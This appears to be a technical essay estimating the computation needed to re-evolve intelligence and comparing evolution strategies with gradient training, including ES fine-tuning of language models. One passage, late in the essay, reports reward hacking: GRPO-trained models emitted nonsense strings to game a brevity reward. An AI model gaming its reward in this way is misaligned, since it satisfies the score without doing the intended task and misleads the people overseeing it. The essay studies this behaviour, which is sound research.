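Sempere didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. Minecraft needs roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, judging by its recommended hardware. Running one Minecraft world for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to the 10⁴¹ FLOP for the worms' nervous systems. But 10²¹ worms won't fit into one world. Giving each worm its own would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, because the game needs 50 million times as much computing as a worm's nervous system. The total therefore depends mostly on how many animals can share a world. Ahuja and Schmidt cite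 an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. They spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could produce intelligence, and gave up. They also noticed that a simplified world defeats the purpose of the anchor, since the estimate would then depend on a guess about what might be enough.

In a review of Cotra's forecast, Jennifer Lin adds that the simulated brains need bodies with senses and limbs. Lin thinks the simulation could take up a significant share of the total cost, but doesn't expect it to hold up progress, given the state of virtual reality.

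Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a simulated world has to be realistic. AI programs already develop in abstract settings such as games and theorem proving, and a setting built to reward reasoning could work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. Using robots in the real world would remove the need to simulate physics, but they would have to evolve in real time, and repeating the important steps could take millions of years.

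### What an engineer could leave out

Other corrections lower the estimate, because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of intelligence. Where most animals die young, learning has little time to become useful. Much selection acts on immune systems and parasites as they adapt to each other. Mutations recur even when they have killed every previous carrier, and evolution does not use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Populations also get stuck on designs that a human would see how to improve. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals an environment can support, and were probably far larger than an efficient search needs. Survival is also a noisy test of ability. An engineer could avoid much of this waste by choosing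 the tests and mutations deliberately.

Shulman and Bostrom list most of these inefficiencies but could not say how much avoiding them would save. For all they knew, it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Applied to their corrected range, the three figures give very different answers:

| Savings | Low estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
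| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

If evolving a human-level mind took 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a laptop could do it overnight and someone would probably have done it by now, but if it took 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, it may never happen. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the required computation could be reduced enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

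We can make a slightly better estimate from the 7 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Ten million people, each with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would use about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP in that time. Cotra estimates that one human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP from birth to age 32. Suppose that selection added 35 kilobytes, or 280,000 bits, and that a programmer could learn each bit with four evaluations, as in MacKay's model. The search would then take about 1.1 million simulated lives, or 10³⁰ FLOP, which is six orders of magnitude less. Tests shorter than 32 years would reduce this further. But the programmer would have to start with the ape ancestor, and nobody knows how to encode a brain so that each bit has a small, independent effect, as MacKay's rate requires.

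### Whether evolution would succeed again

The estimates so far are for one Earth. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it happened. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and because of it we can't infer from our existence alone how lucky the Earth was.

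An engineer who reruns evolution with fresh random mutations has no guarantee that intelligence will evolve. If it evolves on one suitable planet in a million, the engineer should expect to simulate about a million Earths, which raises Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil would raise the estimate by up to a factor of a million.

How to reason about such cases is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so you should be 100/101 confident of heads. The Self-Indication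 Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. That makes tails 100 times likelier before you see your room number. Seeing the number then favours heads by the same factor, which leaves even odds.

Applied to planets, the Self-Indication Assumption leads to near certainty that intelligence evolves easily, almost without evidence. There would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if intelligence evolves easily than if it doesn't, so the assumption multiplies the odds of easy evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that some may find this objectionable. By the same reasoning, anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

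Anyone who accepts only the Self-Sampling Assumption needs evidence that the selection effect cannot produce. Other species can provide it, because only our own ancestors were bound to have whatever intelligence requires. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a small wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago, and both are impressively intelligent. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

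This evidence leaves open how hard it was to evolve nervous systems and to reach human-level intelligence. All of these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, so nervous systems may still have been very hard to evolve. No other living species has reached human level, but this is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. The brains of octopuses and crows may also work in ways that can't be scaled up.

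The timing of evolution gives a separate clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some locks take a minute on average and others take days. Among those who succeed, the hard locks all seem to take about the same time, because anyone who needed more than an hour is excluded. Similarly, suppose evolution needed several hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than the Earth stays habitable. On a planet where all of them happened, their dates would look like points scattered at random over the habitable period.

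If there were n hard steps, the chance that all of them fall within the first fraction f of Earth's habitable period is fⁿ. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is 0.8⁷, or 21%, which matches Hanson's result. With 20 steps it is about 1%, and with 100 steps about 2 in 10 billion. Under this model, at most one hard step is likely to have happened since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

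But the formula limits only the number of hard steps. A step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would leave the same evidence as a step with odds of one in ten, so evolution may still have needed a few extremely improbable steps. The physicist Brandon Carter thought this likely. He argued that we don't know how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and have no reason to expect that time to be close to the lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared early. Since we appeared late, he concluded that intelligence probably takes much longer than a planet's lifetime to evolve, and that the Earth was lucky.

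The computation needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence depends heavily on which steps required luck. If the improbable steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, a computer scientist can skip them, along with the chemistry organisms use to get energy. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence separately from humans, which suggests that many of the remaining steps needed less luck.

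### Fifty seconds of evolution

Companies have built very capable systems by training neural networks with gradients. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives estimates for two of OpenAI's older models, and Cotra gives one for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The last column of the table shows how long animal brains would take to do the same computation at Cotra's estimated rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

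| System | Training computation (FLOP) | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2 milliseconds |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10²³ | 10 milliseconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 seconds |

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, a run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to eight minutes of evolution. Reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about another 19 years at the same pace. It is hard to imagine that pace lasting so long, since Epoch AI finds that most of the growth since 2010 has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI (2026), the largest known AI data center in November 2026 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, it would need about two trillion years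 to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra used this kind of comparison in 2020 to argue that the evolution anchor is probably too high. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were something like tiny jellyfish. The argument is much stronger now. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, reported that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Whether these models have general intelligence depends on the definition, but they are far more capable than those early animals.

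Training computation isn't a precise guide to ability, either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%.

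So 10⁴¹ FLOP looks like an extremely loose upper bound on what gradient training needs. But the comparison favors language models, because they learn from text that people wrote, and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't include the evolution of those people. A search that starts from simple nervous systems doesn't have human text to learn from.

That kind of search could take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP if the simulated environments had to be realistic, or if Earth was unusually lucky in evolving intelligence. Cotra gave a 10% chance that 2020 methods of any kind would need more computation than the evolution anchor, and thought 25% was also defensible.

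An evolutionary algorithm would still need a lot of compute despite the success of gradient training. At 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated life, the compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 500 evaluations of a candidate with a human-sized brain. At MacKay's four evaluations per binary digit, a search of that size could learn about 125 binary digits, or 16 bytes.

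## What a fitness score tells compared with a gradient

The 16-byte figure applies to a search that learns only each candidate's score. Gradient training uses the same amount of computation to set billions of parameters, and much of the difference comes from how much information each run of the network provides. Evaluating a network with d parameters gives one number. Adding a backward pass gives the gradient, which is d more numbers. The two passes together take about as much computation as three to five evaluations, however large d is.

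An engineer who has only fitness scores could measure the gradient by nudging one parameter at a time and running the network again. A network with a billion parameters would need a billion and one runs for a single training step. Evolutionary algorithms instead change many parameters at once, but this saves fewer runs than one might hope.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The evolution strategies (ES) of the 1960s compared one parent with one child and kept the better of the two. The modern version for neural networks keeps none of its candidates. It starts from one list of parameters, θ, and repeats four steps:

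1. Draw N random noise vectors, ε₁ to ε_N. Each has d entries, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Score the N candidates θ + σεᵢ, where the small number σ sets the size of the noise.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a weight Zᵢ for each candidate.
4. Move θ by (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size.

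This improves the score because, if the score is linear near θ with gradient g, the average of score times noise points along g. A candidate's score then differs from the score at θ by σ(g·ε), which is σ times the sum, over all parameters, of slope times noise. When this difference is multiplied by the noise on one parameter, say the seventh, and averaged over many candidates, the seventh term of the sum contains that noise squared, which averages 1, so the term leaves σ times the seventh slope. Every other term contains a product of two independent noises and averages zero. The same holds for every parameter.

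For example, suppose two parameters have slopes 3 and 4, and we set σ to 1 and skip the third step. The noise vector (1, −0.5) changes the score by 3 − 2 = 1, and (0.5, 1) changes it by 1.5 + 4 = 5.5. Weighting each vector by its score change and averaging gives (1.875, 2.5), which is proportional to (3, 4). The match is exact because the two noise vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so they cover both parameters, whereas thirty noise vectors can't cover a billion parameters.

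Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated how far off the estimate is. Along the gradient, θ moves by α on average, whatever the population size. In each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the gradient, the candidates' contributions have random signs and partly cancel, which leaves a movement of about α/√N. Over all these directions together, the sideways movement is α√((d−1)/N). The alignment between the update and the gradient (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle) is therefore about

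√(N / (N + d))

With a billion parameters and 30 candidates, the alignment with the gradient is 0.00017. Reaching 0.1 would take about 10 million candidates, and reaching 0.5 would take 333 million. A better way of averaging can't help much, because 30 random vectors span a 30-dimensional subspace, which on average contains only 30 billionths of the gradient's squared length.

The sideways movement reduces the gain if the score falls off in those directions. If the score curves downward equally in every direction, the best step with alignment c gains only c² times as much as the best step along the gradient. Since c² is N/(N + d), matching the progress of one gradient step takes about N + d evaluations. When N is far below d, this is about d evaluations, whether the population has 30 members or 3 million. A related theorem in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) doesn't assume such a simple landscape.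 It guarantees convergence if the step size is at most 1/(L(1 + C²/N)), where L is an upper bound on how fast the slope can change and C measures the sampling noise relative to the gradient. For the estimator above, C² is about d, so a small population requires very small steps.

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and training it took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a gradient step takes as much computation as three evaluations, and evolution strategies (ES) need one evaluation per parameter to match each gradient step, evolving the same weights would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the computation used for Grok 4.

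Noisy scores make the estimate worse. If the noise in a score is three times as large as the real differences between candidates, the average movement along the gradient is about a third of α, according to the formula of Dailey and colleagues. A larger σ increases the real differences, but it also makes the estimate less local, because ES follows the gradient of the average score in a region around θ. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) gives an example in which the resulting error grows in proportion to σ√d. The designer has to choose a σ large enough for the real differences to stand out from the noise, but small enough for the slope at θ to be a good guide.

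### What the theorems prove

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved how much worse a method does when it can use only function values, not gradients. They studied problems where the loss is an average over random data and is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also global. At each step, their method draws one data sample and measures the loss on it at θ and at a slightly shifted point θ + uz, where z is a random direction and u is a small number. It then divides the difference between the two losses by u and multiplies z by the result.

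After k steps, a gradient method's error is at most about RG/√k, where R is the size of the search region and G is the typical size of the gradient. A method that uses a pair of function values at each step instead has an error of at most about RG√d/√k, where d is the number of dimensions. Because both bounds shrink with the square root of k, matching the gradient method's bound takes d times as many steps. For example, reaching an error of a tenth of RG takes roughly 100 gradient steps, or 100d pairs of values. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method based on such pairs can do better by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

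Because both values come from the same data sample, the luck of the sample largely cancels out of their difference. When each sample allowed only one measurement, an earlier algorithm had a guarantee of d¹⁶/√k. Someone who evolves networks should therefore give all the candidates in a generation the same test.

The lower bound of Duchi and colleagues relies on the randomness of the data. An exact score could in principle contain much more information. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) describes a game in which a player guesses a hidden string of binary digits. Matching the first digit earns 1 point, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. A single exact score shows which digits were right, so the player can always get the whole string on the second guess. A player who sees only how the guesses rank needs more than n − 1 guesses for a string of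 n digits.

Until 2026 it was open whether some algorithm could use exact values this cleverly on convex problems in general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, proved that none can. They considered all convex functions with a limited slope on a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. An algorithm may use randomness and may choose each query in light of the earlier answers, which covers any evolutionary algorithm. To get within ε of the minimum with a probability of at least one half, it needs at least

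c × d × min(d, 1/ε²) / log(min(d, 1/ε²))

queries, where c is a constant. Gradient methods need on the order of min(d, 1/ε²), so exact values cost about d times as much, apart from logarithms. Take d = 10,000. For ε = 0.1, the estimate is about 100 gradients or a million values. At ε = 0.01 it is 10,000 gradients or 100 million values, and beyond that point the number of values hardly grows, because about d² of them are enough for almost any accuracy.

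The proof uses functions that are hard to minimise, each the largest of k hidden linear functions. Any good answer must point away from the sum of the k hidden vectors. Zhang and colleagues show that one function value gives at most about a log(k)/(dk) share of the information needed about that sum. A gradient of the same function would give one of the k hidden vectors completely, a share of about 1/k.

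Neural networks are not convex, so these results only suggest what happens in training. The bounds describe the worst function in a class. Adding nonconvex functions can only make that worst case harder, but a particular network may be much easier. Knowing more about the function also helps. Li and Tan (2018), in *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, note that a searcher who knows the function is a perfectly round bowl can find its bottom from d + 1 values, but that is still about d evaluations. The penalty becomes much smaller only if most of the d directions don't matter.

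### Counting bits on a string of digits

The penalty can be calculated almost exactly for strings of binary digits. In the standard test problem, OneMax, a string's score is the number of its n digits that match a hidden target. If the target is all 1s, this score is the fitness function in MacKay's model.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm for this problem keeps one string, copies it, flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy unless it is worse. If k digits are still wrong, the copy is better when exactly one wrong digit flips and all the others stay the same, which has a probability of at least k/(en), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/k evaluations. Adding up the waits for every k gives about e × n × ln n, or roughly 19,000 evaluations for 1,000 digits. A random string starts with about 500 wrong digits, and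 the last 17 take about as long to fix as the other 483, because most mutations by then hit digits that are already right. The last digit alone takes about 2,700 evaluations.

A better selection rule wouldn't help, because every algorithm using only this kind of mutation needs at least about e × n × ln n evaluations to solve OneMax, whatever its population size and however it picks parents. Sudholt (2018) proved this in *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time*, and also showed that such algorithms can't optimize any function with a single best string faster than they solve OneMax.

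Flipping exactly one random digit per copy reduces the number of evaluations to about n ln n, or 6,900, and according to Doerr no mutation operator that treats all positions and both digits alike can do much better. Recombination removes the ln n factor. *Fast Mutation in Crossover-based Algorithms* (Antipov, Buzdalov and Doerr, 2022) analyses an algorithm that makes several heavily mutated copies, picks the best one and crosses it with the unchanged parent, so that each child takes only a few digits from the mutant. Some children keep a good change without the harmful ones that came with it. If the algorithm draws the strength of the mutation at random from a suitable distribution, the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to n.

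An orderly search needs only n + 1 evaluations, because it can flip the digits one at a time from left to right and keep each change that helps. Turing's example of the number 81 illustrates the same point.

No algorithm that only compares pairs of candidates can do much better than that. The target could be any of 2ⁿ strings, so identifying it takes n bits of information. A comparison with two possible outcomes gives at most one bit, which makes about 1,000 comparisons necessary for 1,000 digits. (If ties count as a third outcome, a comparison can give 1.6 bits, and the minimum falls to about 630.)

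An exact score is a number between 0 and 1,000, so it can give up to 10 bits, and by the same argument the search needs at least about 100 evaluations. Doerr reports a method that needs about twice as many. It scores about 200 random strings, then works out which target fits all the scores. It needs more than the minimum because nearly all random strings score close to 500, so each score carries only about half the possible information. Ranking all the candidates so far, instead of comparing them in pairs, also reduces the number of evaluations to the order of n/log n.

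If the digits could take values in between, a gradient would give the right direction for all 1,000 at once.

| What the search uses | Evaluations | For 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient | 1, plus a backward pass | 1 |
| Exact scores | n/log₂ n to 2n/log₂ n | 100 to 200 |
| Comparisons, flipping digits in order | n + 1 | 1,001 |
| Comparisons, flipping one random digit | n ln n | 6,900 |
| Comparisons, flipping each digit with probability 1/n | e × n × ln n | 19,000 |

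Li and Tan do the same kind of counting for ES. An older type of ES, which picks the best 5 of 10 candidates and ignores their order, uses about 8 bits per generation. CMA-ES, a variant that also adapts the shape of its noise, uses the order of the best 5 as well, for a total of 15 bits. A complete ranking of 30 candidates contains 108 bits. For a network with a billion parameters, the signs of the gradient alone contain a billion bits, though most of them may be unnecessary.

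### When the penalty shrinks

Some sideways movement is harmless, although the alignment formula counts all of it as waste. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If an engineer feeds the model every input twice, with a separate weight for each copy, the number of parameters doubles, but only the sum of each pair of weights affects the predictions. Noise that pushes the two weights in opposite directions by equal amounts therefore has no effect. The number of directions that matter, called the effective or intrinsic dimension, stays the same.

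The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves in each of d perpendicular directions, where d is the number of parameters. *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the effective rank r as the sum of these curvatures divided by the largest one. If all directions curve equally, r equals d. *DPZero* (2023) gives the example of a loss whose second-largest curvature is half the largest, whose third-largest is a third of it, and so on. With a billion parameters, r is then about 21.

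The number of evaluations ES needs depends more on r than on d. In the model of Dailey and colleagues, an update with step size α raises fitness by α times the length of the gradient and lowers it by α²/(2N) times the sum of the curvatures. With the best α, matching the progress of one gradient step takes about r evaluations when N is smaller than r. This explains how ES can fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters using 30 candidates per step, although it moves the model about 15,000 units sideways for every unit along the gradient.

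*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the network's outputs instead of its parameters. A training step on one example changes the output on another by an amount that depends on the inner product of their gradients. Projecting the gradients onto a few hundred random directions roughly preserves this product, however many parameters the network has. The error depends on the number of directions and the size of the network's output.

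Measurements on language models mostly support a low effective dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters worked as well as adjusting all of them. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) cites many studies in which nearly all of a network's curvatures were close to zero and a few were large. *Neural Thickets* (2026) mentions a model that learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It estimated effective ranks between single digits and the low teens for a model with half a billion parameters, but concluded that the simple low-rank picture holds only partly at that scale.

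All of this evidence concerns fine-tuning, where gradients have already put most of the model's knowledge into its weights. Bit counting suggests that starting from random weights is much harder. At 108 bits per generation, a network would need at least about 9 million generations of 30 candidates each to store a billion bits of knowledge. So a low effective dimension during fine-tuning doesn't show that ES could have trained GPT-2 with little compute.

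The design of the score also affects how many noise vectors ES needs per step. ES can fine-tune a language model with one if the score is cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gives to the right answer. Pass-or-fail scores have often needed about 30. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute most of this gap to the score and to the standardization in step 3. When they removed the standardization, populations of two were enough to improve models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks. Pass-or-fail scores often tie, and a tie doesn't show which candidate is better. Two candidates that each have an even chance of answering each of 16 questions correctly will tie 14% of the time if their answers are independent. Similar candidates make similar mistakes, so ties are more common in practice.

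ES also suits long tasks, for a different reason. When a system acts in the world for many steps and gets one score at the end, backpropagation can't trace the score back through the world. Reinforcement learning then usually estimates the gradient by randomising each action and reinforcing the actions that preceded a good result. More steps mean more random choices, and the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion. ES draws its noise once, before the run starts, so a longer run adds no noise of this kind. ES still needs candidates to score differently. If every string of 1,000 binary digits scores zero except the target, Doerr shows that no method beats guessing at random without repeats, which takes about 2⁹⁹⁹ guesses on average.

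Some problems have no usable gradient. Duchi and colleagues mention simulations and auctions, where the optimizer receives only the result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models to judge their own knowledge, using a score that compares a model's answer with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Standard gradient training has trouble with a score that links two outputs, while ES needs only the final number. Circuit layouts and program source code also lack a usable gradient, because they change in discrete steps.

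Parallel computing can make the search faster, but it doesn't reduce the penalty. Each machine can test one candidate and return a single number, and as long as N is well below the effective dimension, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the progress per step. In fine-tuning, adding machines soon stops helping. On a Sudoku task, Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per step stopped growing at a population of about 30.

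Algorithms that keep only the best child also gain little from large populations. Doerr reports that on OneMax, mutation-only algorithms that create λ children at a time need on the order of n/log λ + (n log n)/λ generations. The second term shrinks quickly as λ grows, but the first shrinks slowly, because without recombination an algorithm can't combine improvements that different children found in the same generation. ES avoids this by averaging over all its candidates.

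## Evolving the weights of neural networks

By these estimates, ES should need more candidates as networks grow, unless most of the new parameters don't matter. Researchers have now evolved the weights of networks with 150,000 to 14 billion parameters. Size predicts the results poorly, and it matters much more whether the network was trained with gradients before the search.

### Networks with millions of parameters

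Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied ES to deep networks in 2017, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Starting from random weights, they trained networks to play Atari video games and to control simulated bodies, and ES did about as well as reinforcement learning with gradients. ES suits these tasks because they are long.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes two more experiments from the same year. Felipe Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm without crossover, which keeps the best networks and adds noise to copies of them, and got encouraging results with up to about four million parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network of about three million parameters and found that ES could come close to ordinary gradient training if the population was large enough. According to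 Qiu and colleagues, the ES experiments of this period used populations of 10,000 or more. (*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* gives a lower figure for Salimans and colleagues, at most 1,440.) With 10,000 candidates and three million parameters, the alignment formula gives about 0.06, so each update was still almost perpendicular to the gradient.

Progress to larger networks was slow. In 2024 a genetic algorithm that fine-tuned about 9.5 million parameters of a language network did worse than Adam, a standard gradient method. A theoretical analysis from 2019 had found that the effort of searching over parameters grows with the square of their number. Many researchers concluded that language models, with billions of parameters, were too large to evolve.

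### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues tried it anyway, and used a population of 30. They started from language models that gradients had already trained on large amounts of text, and changed every weight. Each step of their algorithm works like this:

1. Pick 30 random seeds. A seed is a number from which a random number generator always produces the same noise, so the computer can store 30 seeds instead of 30 lists of billions of numbers.
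2. For each seed, generate the noise, multiply it by σ = 0.001 and add it to the model one layer at a time. Let the noisy model answer a batch of questions, then subtract the noise again.
3. Score the answers and standardise the 30 scores.
4. Regenerate each noise vector from its seed, multiply it by its standardised score and by α/30, where α = 0.0005, and add it to the weights.

The noisy models always pick the most probable next word, so their scores differ only because their weights differ. Qiu and colleagues left out the usual refinements, such as testing each noise vector with both signs, to see how well the algorithm works without them.

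Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared ES with two reinforcement-learning methods. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to each question, and backpropagation makes the words of the above-average answers more probable. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older method that usually trains a second network to predict the reward. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, using the best of five reinforcement-learning set-ups for each model.

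| Model (billions of parameters) | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 (1.5) | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7) | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2 (1) | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES beat reinforcement learning on every model with a single choice of σ and α, although Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. The size of the lead depends on the reinforcement-learning implementation. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, the best reinforcement-learning result for the 3-billion-parameter model was 32.5%. The February 2026 version includes stronger implementations, the best of which reaches 43.8%. The gain is larger for the smallest model, from at most 0.5%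 with the weaker implementations to 13.5% with the stronger ones, almost level with ES. Qiu and colleagues still write that reinforcement learning fails on some models, but their updated results suggest that much of that failure came from the implementation.

The same algorithm raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%. Qiu and colleagues report no reinforcement-learning results for comparison on either task.

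### ES against reinforcement learning

The two methods perform more similarly where other researchers have worked hard on the reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qiu and colleagues compared three ES runs with three published models trained with PPO or GRPO from the same starting point. The ES models solved 76.6% to 80.6% of the problems and the published models 78.0% to 80.6%, up from 53.0% before fine-tuning.

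Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ran both methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 200 training questions for each of four tasks:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

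ES leads on all four tasks after 300 steps, but it uses much more compute. Its 30 candidates each answer 200 questions at every step, for a total of 1.8 million answers. GRPO generates eight answers per question over 20 passes through the questions, for a total of 32,000. The gap in arithmetic operations is smaller, roughly ten to one, because GRPO also runs a forward and a backward pass on each answer. ES doesn't have to store gradients, however, and machines that share the work only need to exchange seeds and scores.

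Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES gives more consistent results. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers, with four runs per setting, the standard deviation of the final reward was at most 0.008 for ES and between 0.038 and 0.062 for GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also found less variation with ES. Over three runs, accuracy on Countdown right after training on it had a standard deviation of 0.7 points with ES and 4.9 with GRPO.

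The other claim is that ES is less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. In the same experiment, the reward depended only on how short the answers were. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless Qiu and colleagues added a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. ES got a similar reward with no penalty and never produced nonsense. Their explanation is that ES improves the average score of many models with similar weights, and a trick that works for one exact setting of the weights usually fails for nearby ones. GRPO also picks words at random during training, so it can pick a nonsense symbol that earns a reward.

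This evidence is plausible but narrow, since it comes from one model and one very simple reward. The explanation also covers only fragile ways of cheating, because ES does not select against cheating that works for all the neighbouring models.

### Why thirty candidates are enough

Qiu and colleagues found it counterintuitive that 30 candidates were enough to optimize billions of parameters. They suggested that the reason might be the low intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues had found in fine-tuning. Later experiments support this and show where the rest of the weights' movement goes.

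Hoy and colleagues measured how far each method moved the weights, as a straight-line distance in parameter space. After training on Countdown, ES had moved the model 87 units and GRPO had moved it 1. The large figure is what pure noise would produce. If the scores had no connection to the weights, each step would shift every weight by a random amount with variance α²/N, and after T steps the expected squared distance would be

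α² × T × d / N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, T = 100 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion parameters. The formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 87 units. After four tasks (400 steps), it predicts a distance of 173 units, the same as the measured distance.

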